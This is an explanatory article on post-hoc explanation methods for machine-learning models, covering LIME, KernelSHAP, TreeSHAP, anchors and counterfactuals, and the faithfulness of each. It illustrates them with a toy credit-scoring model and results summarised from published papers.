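# Explaining a model from its inputs and outputs: post-hoc explanation methods and their faithfulness

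## What does it mean to explain a model from its inputs and outputs?

A post-hoc explanation describes a machine-learning model after training, without changing it. Many such explanations use only the model's inputs and outputs. An analyst feeds the model altered inputs, records the outputs, and fits a simpler model to the pairs, such as a short list of weights or a small decision tree. LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used methods, both work this way. People then use the simpler model to explain why the original gave a particular output, and the dispute over these methods is about how far the simpler model should be trusted as a substitute.

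For this purpose, a trained model is a function f that takes an input x, such as the details on a loan application, and returns an output f(x), such as a credit score. The entries of x are its features. Training adjusts the numbers inside f until its outputs fit a set of examples, so nobody has to write or even know the resulting rule. The model is a black box if its owner keeps its inner workings secret or if they are too complicated to understand.

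A toy model makes it possible to check claims about explanations by hand. Suppose a lender scores applicants on three yes/no features: high income (I), low debt (D) and postcode (P, which is 1 for people in one particular district). The score is

f = 0.2 + 0.6 × I × D

| High income (I) | Low debt (D) | Score if P = 0 | Score if P = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
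| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The applicant with all three features equal to 1 scores 0.8. Postcode is not in the formula, so it never affects the score. Income and debt raise the score only together.

### Why people want explanations

One reason to explain a model is to debug it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, cites a medical data set in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome. A model that relies on the ID number does well on the test data but may fail on new patients. Accuracy figures don't reveal this fault, but a list of influential features with "patient ID" near the top would.

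Someone whom a lender has turned down needs an explanation to know what to dispute. An applicant with a high income and a high recorded debt needs to know that the debt entry is the one worth disputing, and that complaining about postcodes would not help. Scientists want explanations because a network may have picked up a relationship in the data that nobody had noticed. Craven and Shavlik argued in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* that a readable description of the network would let people review such discoveries.

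Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners what they had wanted from explanations in a recent project. Of these, 58.8% wanted to understand patterns in data, 58.8% to enhance trust, 52.9% to debug, and only 8.8% to comply with regulations. The sample is small, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond.

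### Reading, opening up and probing

If a model is simple enough, we can read exactly how it works from its form. The toy model and a short decision tree are both glass-box models in this sense. Size matters as much as type. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can take in a linear model in which hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly, even if every weight is visible.

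Other researchers study the computation inside the model, an approach now called mechanistic interpretability. They need access to the model's internals, which are hard to understand. Craven (1996) gave two reasons for this in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, when a typical network had only hundreds or thousands of parameters. The parameters interact, so the effect of one feature depends on the values of others, and a meaningful concept often corresponds to a pattern across many units rather than to a single one.

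Probing a model from outside requires only the ability to run f on inputs of one's choosing. The same procedure therefore works on a neural network, a forest of decision trees or a competitor's product, which is why the literature calls these methods model-agnostic. But the analyst sees only the model's responses and has to infer everything else.

Published terminology does not clearly separate these approaches. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, review papers have "universally failed" to distinguish explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model. The term "post-hoc" is also ambiguous, since Moshkovitz and colleagues apply it to both probing and the analysis of internals.

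### The recipe in four steps

Most methods that probe from outside follow one recipe:

1. Choose inputs to try.
2. Record the model's outputs.
3. Fit something simple to the pairs.
4. Report the fit as the explanation.

*Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation* (Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues, 2019) divides the work in almost the same way. Its sampling and intervention stages together make up the choice of inputs, and its aggregation stage covers everything from taking an average to training a small model.

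The inputs in step 1 are usually perturbations, altered copies of a real input made to see how the output changes. Often the aim is to find out what the model would do without a certain feature. A model that expects three features will not run on two, so the removal has to be simulated. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) finds that 26 existing methods, including LIME and SHAP, are based on simulated removal. Some methods replace the feature with zero or another neutral value, and others average over values drawn from the data. A few train a separate model for each subset of features, so they no longer query the original f. The paper identifies the underlying logic as John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which is to remove one circumstance, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the effect disappears.

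Altering features one at a time can produce combinations that never occur. If everyone in the lender's records with a high income also has low debt, a high earner with high debt is an off-data input. The model will still return a number for it, but the training data hasn't constrained that number. Scholbeck and colleagues note that two standard methods have this problem whenever features are correlated.

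The toy model has only eight possible inputs, so an analyst can record them all in step 2. A model with thirty yes/no features has more than a billion, so in practice analysts record only a sample.

For step 3, suppose the analyst fits a weighted sum of the three features to all eight input–output pairs by least squares, counting each pair equally. The result is

g = 0.05 + 0.3 × I + 0.3 × D + 0 × P

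At each of the eight inputs, g differs from f by exactly 0.15. It is too low when income and debt are both favourable or both unfavourable, and too high when only one is favourable. Step 4 turns the fit into the statement that high income adds 0.3, low debt adds 0.3, and postcode adds nothing. This is correct about postcode, but it presents income and debt as separate bonuses when f uses them as a joint condition, and a reader who sees only the three weights cannot tell.

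### Surrogates, attributions and baselines

The function g is a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to reproduce the outputs of f, the model being explained. It is a global surrogate because it covers every input. A local surrogate only has to match f near one input, and LIME builds one for each prediction it explains.

Explanations in general can be local or global, and the two can differ sharply. High income adds 0.6 points for an applicant with low debt and nothing for an applicant with high debt. If half of all applicants have low debt, high income adds 0.3 points on average. That average is correct as a global statement but describes no individual applicant. Scholbeck and colleagues similarly warn that partial dependence, a standard global method that averages the model's response to a feature over the data, can obscure relationships when features interact.

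Many methods report a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number meant to measure its contribution to a prediction. The crudest way to compute one is to switch off one feature at a time. For the applicant who scores 0.8, switching off high income lowers the score by 0.6, switching off low debt also lowers it by 0.6, and changing the postcode has no effect. These numbers add up to 1.2, but switching off all three features together lowers the score by only 0.6. The sum is too high because income and debt each get full credit for an effect that requires both. Shapley values, which SHAP borrows from cooperative game theory, divide such joint effects among the features so that the numbers add up to the effect of switching off all the features together.

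The total that attributions should add up to depends on the baseline, which is the reference input or set of inputs against which the prediction is compared. An applicant with all three features at 0 scores 0.2, which leaves 0.6 points to account for, while the average over all eight possible applicants is 0.35, which leaves 0.45. Attributions are complete when they add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output over the baseline. The baseline is the analyst's choice rather than a fact about the model, and it determines which question the attributions answer.

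### Three ways of being true to a model

Writers use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" loosely. Moshkovitz and colleagues, for instance, use "high fidelity" for both agreement with a model's internal reasoning and agreement with its output behaviour. An explanation can have one without the other, so it helps to name them separately.

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the model's outputs on a stated set of inputs. If the lender approves every score above 0.5, the surrogate g makes the same decision as f on all eight inputs, so its fidelity for decisions is 100%, even though each of its scores is off by 0.15. Craven and Shavlik measured agreement on decisions when they extracted trees from neural networks. On heart-disease data, their tree matched the network's answer in 94.1% of test cases and the correct answer in 81.8%. Because fidelity measures agreement with the network rather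 than accuracy, a tree's fidelity is higher when it repeats the network's mistakes.

Whether an explanation fits a model can depend on the stated set of inputs. If every applicant in the records has either all three of the toy model's features or none of them, the rule "0.8 inside the district, 0.2 outside" reproduces every score. Postcode is then a proxy feature, which carries information about income and debt because the three occur together in the data.

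An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it correctly states how the model's outputs respond to its inputs. The postcode rule fails because moving an applicant across the district boundary does not change the output of f. The surrogate g is right about postcode but wrong about income, because under g losing a high income lowers the output by 0.3 for every applicant. This explanation is correct for all eight inputs: "High income adds 0.6 if debt is low and nothing otherwise; low debt adds 0.6 if income is high and nothing otherwise; postcode has no effect." Few real models can be described so briefly. Ribeiro and colleagues ask only that an explanation match the model's behaviour near the input being explained because, they argue, complete faithfulness is often impossible unless the explanation is a complete description of the model.

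Mechanistic faithfulness means that the explanation correctly states which computation inside the model produces the outputs. Suppose a second lender's program computes

0.2 + 0.6 × I × D × P + 0.6 × I × D × (1 − P)

Whichever value P takes, one of the last two terms is zero and the other equals 0.6 × I × D, so this program gives every applicant the same score as f. Postcode has no effect on the score at either lender, even though the second lender's program uses it, and no set of queries can tell the two programs apart. The central disagreement about this approach is how much the difference between having no effect and not being used matters for real models.

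### From rule extraction to SHAP

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a short history of the field, trace its roots to regression modelling more than 200 years ago and to rule-based learning from the 1960s. The probing of trained neural networks grew out of a line of work called rule extraction. One of its first methods, which Saito and Nakano published in 1988, set a network's inputs to on or off and looked for if-then rules that agreed with its answers. The search was enormous. As Craven explains in his thesis, n yes/no features allow 3ⁿ possible rules, because each feature can appear in a rule, appear negated or be absent, and Saito and Nakano had to cap the length of the rules they considered. By 1995 the field was large enough for a survey, in which Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*,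 warned that neural networks might not realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation. Craven and Shavlik then recast the task as ordinary machine learning. Their algorithm, TREPAN, treats the network as an oracle that will label any input put to it, and grows a decision tree from the answers. Since it needs only the answers, they observed, it could be applied to other opaque models as well. (In Craven's thesis a "local" method is one that extracts rules unit by unit inside the network, which is nearly the opposite of what the word suggests to a reader today.)

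*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), a position paper, sorts earlier work into two strands. Craven and Shavlik, and later Baehrens and colleagues (2010), trained a readable model on a black box's predictions, while Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) perturbed inputs and observed how the output changed. LIME combined the two strands in 2016 and applied them to one prediction at a time. Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, identified a class of additive methods, and proved that only one solution in that class has a certain set of desirable properties. Research has since spread to other topics. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 18% were on feature attribution and saliency maps (which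 highlight the influential parts of an image), 31% on concept-based explanations, and 19% on mechanistic interpretability. But 70.6% of the 34 people they surveyed used feature attribution, by 16 different techniques. When asked how they had evaluated their explanations, 23.5% of the 34 said they had either not checked faithfulness or assumed it.

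## How do LIME and similar methods explain a single prediction?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) applies the four-step recipe to a single prediction. It runs the model on several thousand altered copies of the input and fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

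### From an input to a list of weights

LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, which need not be the features that the model uses. In a text, the parts are words, even if the classifier works on long lists of numbers that stand for words. In an image, they are superpixels, patches of adjoining pixels that look alike. In a table, the standard software cuts each numerical column at its quartiles, so a part is a statement such as "debt is in the second-lowest quarter". LIME represents the original input as x′, a string with a 1 for each part.

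LIME then switches parts off at random. Each altered copy has its own string z′, with a 1 for every part it keeps and a 0 for every part it loses. The model can't run on this string, so LIME converts z′ back into an ordinary input z. According to *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME and its variants by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), the usual approach is to delete a missing word or replace it with a placeholder, and to fill a missing superpixel with a neutral colour, such as the mean intensity.

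LIME uses a different procedure for tables. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes it based on the software's code. For each column, LIME picks one of the four quartiles at random and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the quartile's edges. The column counts as "on" if the original value is in the same quartile. Because LIME draws each column separately, the copies don't preserve correlations between columns, and many may be off-data inputs.

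LIME runs the model on every copy and weights the copy by its closeness to the original, using a formula called a kernel:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. The explanation is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

L adds up the squared differences between the model's output and the surrogate's over all the copies, giving more weight to closer copies. Ω penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues restrict g to linear models and set Ω to zero if g uses at most K parts and to infinity if it uses more. Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so they choose the K parts with the lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients by weighted least squares. The tabular software uses ridge regression by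 default, which shrinks all coefficients slightly. Garreau and von Luxburg found almost no difference between ridge and ordinary least squares with the default 5,000 copies.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the words with the largest coefficients included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned from the message headers, which could not be detected from its accuracy.

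They also described two limits of the method. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole image, so no list of present and absent superpixels can explain it. And if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested estimating how well the explanation matches the model on the altered copies and showing the user that estimate.

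### LIME on the toy lender

The applicant with high income, low debt and a postcode in the district scores 0.8. Only eight inputs are possible, so an analyst can use all of them instead of a random sample. If all eight have equal weight, the best linear fit is the surrogate g from the previous section, 0.05 + 0.3 × I + 0.3 × D, which is off by 0.15 on every input. Its mean squared error is therefore 0.0225, while the scores have a variance of 0.0675, so it explains two thirds of the variance.

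The weighting can instead favour copies close to the applicant. If each changed feature multiplies a copy's weight by r, the income and debt coefficients both become 0.6 / (1 + r), and the fit explains 2 / (2 + r) of the weighted variance.

| Weight multiplier per changed feature (r) | Coefficient of income | Coefficient of debt | Coefficient of postcode | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
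| 1 (no weighting) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 67% |
| 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 80% |
| 1/4 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 | 89% |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row, but an analyst could report that high income adds 0.3 points or 0.48 points, depending on the kernel. Although the fit improves down the table, no row shows that income and debt affect the prediction only in combination.

An applicant with high income and high debt scores 0.2. With r = 1/2, the coefficients for this applicant are 0.2 for high income and 0.4 for low debt. But income has no effect on the score when debt is high. The income coefficient is 0.2 because income does affect the score for the copies with low debt. This coefficient shrinks towards zero only as the neighbourhood becomes very small.

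### How large is the neighbourhood?

The choice of neighbourhood can even reverse the sign of a coefficient. Consider the function f(x) = x³ − x at the point x = 0, where the curve falls with a slope of −1. A least-squares line fitted to the curve over the interval from −a to a has a slope of

3a²/5 − 1

Over [−1, 1] the slope is −0.4, so the explanation would be that increasing x lowers the output. Over [−2, 2] the slope is +1.4, so the explanation would be that increasing x raises it. Over about [−1.29, 1.29] the slope is zero and x seems not to matter. The quality of the fit doesn't settle which neighbourhood to use, because the line explains 70% of the variance over [−1, 1] and 64% over [−2, 2].

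Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved a general result that explains this. They studied a simplified LIME that draws copies from a bell curve centred on the input and fits an unweighted linear model, without dividing columns into quartiles. With enough copies, each coefficient equals the average slope of f in that direction over the neighbourhood. For the cubic, this average is 3σ² − 1, where σ is the standard deviation of the bell curve, so it turns positive once σ exceeds about 0.58. A smaller σ keeps the average closer to the slope at the input itself, but it also loosens the limit they proved on how fast explanations can change between nearby inputs, which is inversely proportional to σ.

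LIME's default neighbourhood for tables is wide. The software's weight for a copy depends only on how many columns fall in a different quartile from the original:

weight = exp(−(number of differing columns) / 2ν²)

Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width ν as √(0.75d), where d is the number of columns. With this width, a copy that differs from the original in every column still gets 51% of the full weight. Other papers give the default as 0.75√d, which lowers that weight to 41%. The weighting therefore does little to separate near copies from far ones.

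Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, tested LIME on a two-dimensional data set shaped like two interlocking crescents. They trained a random forest on the data and plotted the straight boundary that LIME inferred for three inputs in different places. The three lines had similar slopes, although the forest's actual boundary ran in different directions near each input. LIME had approximated the overall shape of the boundary, so features that mattered everywhere obscured those that mattered only locally.

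Narrowing the kernel helped only a little. Laugel and colleagues got better results by searching for the nearest point where the forest's decision changes and drawing the copies around it. On credit data, the surrogate's local fidelity, measured in a small ball around the input, was 0.67 with default LIME, 0.70 with a tuned kernel and 0.85 with the new sampling. However, the surrogate now approximates the boundary closest to the applicant, which may be some distance away.

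### Does LIME explain simple models correctly?

If a method fails on a model people already understand, there is little reason to trust it on a neural network. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, therefore worked out what a simplified LIME returns for a linear model when it is fitted to many perturbed copies of the input. The coefficient for each feature is proportional to the model's true slope for that feature, so features the model ignores get zero.

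However, the constant of proportionality differs between features. One experiment used the model f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other features that had no effect. With a kernel width of 1, LIME correctly gave those eight features coefficients of zero, apart from sampling noise, but its coefficients for x₁ and x₂ were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two features matter equally. With a width of 0.53, the coefficient for x₂ vanished but the one for x₁ did not. Garreau and von Luxburg concluded that users shouldn't rely much on the size of the coefficients.

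LIME can give a feature a coefficient near zero because it replaces the feature's value with a yes/no indicator of whether that value falls in the same quartile as the input's. When the model being explained is linear, the coefficient reflects the difference between the model's average output inside that quartile and its average output outside it. If the input is in one of the two middle quartiles, the values outside include both lower and higher ones, whose effects on the average can cancel.

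The vanishing at 0.53 depended on a particular kernel width and on the simplified version's measure of distance. But Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for the default software, in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, implies that a feature can vanish there too. Suppose a linear credit model subtracts 0.1 points for every £1,000 of debt, and the sampled debts average £1,000, £2,000, £3,000 and £6,000 in the four quartiles. For an applicant in the third quartile, the average debt in that quartile equals the average of the other three, £3,000, so LIME gives debt a coefficient of zero, whatever the kernel width. This is correct as a comparison between ranges, but the applicant would take it to mean that debt doesn't matter, when paying off £1,000 would raise the score by 0.1 points.

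Dividing columns into quartiles also gives all inputs in the same set of quartiles the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, while two almost identical inputs on either side of a quartile boundary can get completely different ones. For decision trees and similar models, which split the input space into boxes, Garreau and von Luxburg found artefacts that may mislead users. They also proved that, for any model, the default software gives unused features a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. It would therefore correctly give postcode a weight of about zero for the toy lender, which doesn't use postcode to set scores. They proved too that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations.

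Results for text and images are similar. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) found that LIME gives meaningful explanations of linear models and simple decision trees. According to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), LIME's coefficients for smooth image models resemble the values from integrated gradients, summed over each superpixel. Integrated gradients is another attribution method, which accumulates the model's slopes along a path from a baseline image to the real one. These results cover models much simpler than the ones people usually want to explain.

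### Repeated runs

LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise, because distant copies have little weight. But Knab and colleagues list instability among LIME's five main problems, and note that a user who sees an explanation change can't tell whether the method or the model caused it.

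More copies reduce the noise. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the coefficients approach fixed values as the number of copies grows. In their experiments, they usually reported 100 runs per input. Their guarantee is weaker for narrow kernels, which give most copies almost no weight, so only a few determine the fit. A user who narrows the kernel to make an explanation more local will therefore usually need more copies to keep it stable.

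LIME's instability in practice depends on the data and settings. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) ran standard LIME repeatedly on eight tabular data sets and compared the lists of coefficients by cosine similarity, where 1 means that two lists are proportional. The average similarities ranged from 0.980 to 0.999. This measure depends mostly on the largest coefficients, so smaller ones may still have changed rank. The linear surrogates were consistent but often fitted poorly. On California housing data, the average similarity was 0.999, but the surrogate explained only 30% of the variance in the model's outputs.

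### More flexible surrogates

Researchers have proposed many fixes for LIME, most of which change how it draws its copies or replace its linear surrogate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) introduced HF-LIME, which does both. It draws copies from a ball around the input instead of sampling the whole range of the data and then weighting the results. Its surrogate is made of linear pieces joined at bends, so it can follow a curved boundary.

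Shrestha and colleagues compared HF-LIME with LIME and with LEMON, an earlier method that uses the same ball sampling but keeps a linear surrogate. They used five data sets, three model types and six kernel widths, and measured the typical gap between the surrogate's output and the model's predicted probability. HF-LIME's error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, so better sampling accounts for most of HF-LIME's improvement over LIME.

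LIME's fit was extremely poor in one case, a neural network trained on breast-cancer data, where its error at the default width was 0.985 on a probability scale from 0 to 1. A surrogate that always output 0.5 would have had a lower error. HF-LIME's error was 0.287, and LEMON's was 0.228. The comparison favours the newer methods, since the test points came from the same kind of ball that those methods use for fitting. The errors also measure the surrogate's fit, not the quality of the feature scores that a user reads. HF-LIME produces those scores by adding up the coefficients of all the pieces that involve a feature, including pieces that are zero at the input itself.

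Bouyahia and Kalogeratos kept LIME's sampling but replaced its surrogate with a neural decision tree. They first fit an ordinary decision tree to the copies, then rewrite it as a small neural network in which each sharp split becomes a gradual transition, and adjust the network to match the model more closely. The model they explained was a neural network with four hidden layers. Fidelity in the table is R², the share of the variance in the model's outputs that the surrogate explains, and stability is the cosine similarity between repeated runs.

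| Data set | Fidelity, linear | Fidelity, neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.860 | 0.994 | 0.943 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.518 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.632 | 0.984 | 0.931 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
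| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural tree fitted better on seven of the eight data sets and worse on Ames Housing, and it was less stable on all eight. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that the extra variation reflects a more expressive surrogate and may help users find a better explanation. It may help a researcher who can compare many runs, but a declined applicant normally receives only one explanation.

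### Anchors and counterfactual explanations

Two related methods explain a single decision without assigning weights to features. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed anchors in 2018. An anchor is an if-then rule that the input satisfies, and other inputs that satisfy it nearly always get the same decision. The rule's precision is how often altered copies of the input that satisfy it get the same decision as the original. Its coverage is the proportion of all inputs to which it applies. The method looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those whose precision exceeds a threshold, such as 95%.

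Suppose the toy lender approves scores above 0.5 and all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. For the applicant who scores 0.8, the candidate rules compare as follows:

| Rule for approval | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 50% | 50% |
| High income and low debt | 100% | 25% |
| High income, low debt and in the district | 100% | 12.5% |

The anchor is "high income and low debt", the joint condition that LIME's coefficients leave out. It doesn't show how far the score would move if the condition failed. A prediction can also have more than one anchor. If an applicant has a low income and high debt, either fact alone guarantees rejection, so "low income" and "high debt" are equally good anchors.

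Precision depends on which copies the method tests. If all eight combinations occur equally often, the rule "in the district" has a precision of 25% for approval. If the copies come from records in which every applicant has either all three features or none, the rule's precision is 100% and its coverage equals that of any correct rule. Postcode, a proxy feature, then qualifies as an anchor.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision. Formally, it is the input x* that minimises the distance d(x, x*) among all inputs that receive a different decision from x. An applicant with a high income and high debt would learn that low debt would have led to approval. One with a low income and high debt would need to change both. Laugel and colleagues use the same search to place their copies. Their algorithm tries points in a growing sphere around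 the input until the decision changes.

Which change is smallest depends on how the analyst measures distance, for example on whether £1,000 of debt counts as a bigger change than £1,000 of income. Different changes can also tie for smallest. The approved applicant would lose the loan either by losing the high income or by taking on high debt, so a counterfactual that mentions only one of these omits half of the condition. Running the model once confirms that a proposed change flips the decision, but confirming that no smaller change would do so requires a search.

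## How do Shapley values divide a prediction among its inputs?

Shapley values divide the difference between a prediction and a reference output among the features. Each feature's share is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added one at a time. The shares add up to the full difference, whereas LIME's coefficients depend on a kernel that the analyst chooses and need not add up to any particular total. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the theory and software that made Shapley values standard in machine learning.

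### Averaging over every order

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out how a group of players could share their joint earnings, given what every smaller group would earn on its own. A function v(S) gives the earnings of each group S. For a prediction, the players are the features, and v(S) is the model's output with the features in S kept at the applicant's values and the rest removed. The simplest way to remove a feature is to set it to a fixed baseline value.

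For the toy lender, f = 0.2 + 0.6 × I × D, the applicant with all three features scores 0.8 and the all-zero baseline scores 0.2. Switching features off one at a time counted this 0.6 difference twice. To compute Shapley values, we start from the baseline, switch the features on in every possible order, and average what each one adds. Income adds nothing if it comes before debt, because debt is still high, and 0.6 if it comes after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so income gets 0.3. Debt gets 0.3 for the same reason and postcode gets 0, so the total is 0.6.

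With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all n! orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, this fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each set of one feature, and 1/3 when S contains both of the others. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution, the change in output when i is added to S.

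Four properties, or axioms, single out this formula. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, state them for models:

- Efficiency: the game-theoretic name for completeness.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features that play interchangeable roles in the model, and have equal values in both the input and the baseline, get equal attributions.
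- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions.

Lundberg and Lee derived the formula from a different set of axioms, which includes consistency. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present. They concluded that any additive method not based on Shapley values must violate either consistency or completeness, and that LIME with its usual kernel can violate both. All of these theorems take v as given, so they determine how to divide v among the features but not how to simulate a feature's removal.

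### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The formula needs v for every subset of features, which is too many to compute for most models. One remedy is to draw some orders at random and average the marginal contributions over those. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses a regression instead. It fits a weighted sum of on/off indicators to the values v(S), exactly as LIME would, but weights each subset by

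weight(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The empty set and the full set get infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to match the reference output and the prediction exactly. With this kernel, squared error and no penalty for complexity, the least-squares coefficients are the Shapley values.

The toy lender shows why, since with three features the six remaining subsets have equal weight. When only income is on, the score stays at the baseline, so the best coefficient for income would be 0. When only income is off, the score is 0.6 below the full prediction, and since the coefficients must add up to 0.6, the best coefficient for income would be 0.6. Least squares gives the mean of these two values, 0.3, which matches the average over the orders.

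*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) classes KernelSHAP as a local linear approximation of the model, but "local" means something different here than in LIME. With ten features, a copy of the input that keeps one or nine of them gets 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. KernelSHAP therefore gives the same weight to a copy that has lost nine features as to a copy that has lost one, even though the first is as far from the original as LIME's copies usually get.

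In practice, KernelSHAP samples subsets. For each subset, it fills in the removed features from multiple background records and averages the outputs. With 1,000 subsets and 100 records, explaining one prediction takes 100,000 runs of f. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an early version of this work, compared penalized regression with averaging over random orders on two decision trees, one using all 10 of its features and one using 3 of 100. Penalized regression gave much more accurate estimates for both trees.

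TreeSHAP avoids sampling, but it only works on decision trees and ensembles of them. Lundberg, Erion and Lee developed it in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) after finding that popular importance scores for trees could fall when a feature's true impact rose. To find v(S), the algorithm walks down the tree, following the applicant's branch at each split on a feature in S. At a split on a removed feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that went that way. It handles all subsets in one pass by tracking how many subsets of each size would reach each branch, so the running time grows with the number of leaves and the square of the depth instead of doubling with every feature. Shapley values are linear, so a feature's value for a sum of trees is the sum of its values for each tree.

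### Two ways to remove a feature

Most applications compare a prediction with the average output over the data rather than with the output for one baseline applicant. To remove a feature, the analyst averages the model's output over values the feature might have had, and there are two common ways to choose these values. Interventional removal draws them from the overall data, regardless of the kept features' values, while conditional removal draws them only from cases that match the kept features.

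Suppose that in the lender's records income and debt are independent, and each takes one of two values with equal probability. Suppose also that everyone in the district has a high income and nobody outside it does. The average score is still 0.35, which leaves 0.45 points to divide. Interventional and conditional removal give different expected scores only when postcode is kept and income is removed. If only postcode is known, interventional removal leaves high and low income equally likely, so the expected score stays at 0.35. Under conditional removal, a postcode in the district implies a high income, so the expected score rises to 0.5. If postcode and debt are both known, the expected score is 0.5 under interventional removal and 0.8 under conditional removal.

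| Order of adding | I, interventional | D, interventional | P, interventional | I, conditional | D, conditional | P, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, D, P | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 |
| I, P, D | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 |
| D, I, P | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| D, P, I | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| P, I, D | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
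| P, D, I | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| **Average** | **0.225** | **0.225** | **0** | **0.10** | **0.25** | **0.10** |

Both sets of averages add up to 0.45, and both are exact Shapley values. But the conditional version gives postcode as much credit as income, although postcode is not in the formula. If the lender deleted the postcode column from its records, income and debt would get 0.225 each under either version. Including that column therefore cuts income's conditional value by more than half and raises debt's, although debt is unrelated to postcode.

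Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using conditional removal. Conditional averages are hard to estimate, so their estimation method, KernelSHAP, approximates them by treating the features as independent. This approximation is interventional removal, so KernelSHAP estimates a different quantity from the one they defined.

TreeSHAP's original method of weighting branches is a hybrid. Scott Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi by email that it assumes features follow "the distribution generated by the tree", so the values can depend on how the tree is arranged. Suppose postcode matches income in 90% of the records instead of all of them. If the tree splits on income and then debt, the method gives postcode a value of 0. A tree that splits on postcode first, and then on income and debt in both branches, can produce the same scores, but the method then gives postcode 0.08. The software later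 added an interventional version.

### Inputs that never occur

Interventional removal gives postcode a value of 0 by evaluating f on applicants who don't exist. To find v for income alone, it keeps the high income and draws debt and postcode from the records. Half of those draws have P = 0, which puts a high earner outside the district. Four of the eight subsets produce nonexistent applicants in this way. Because f is a written formula, its outputs for them are as reliable as its outputs for real applicants, which is not true of a trained model.

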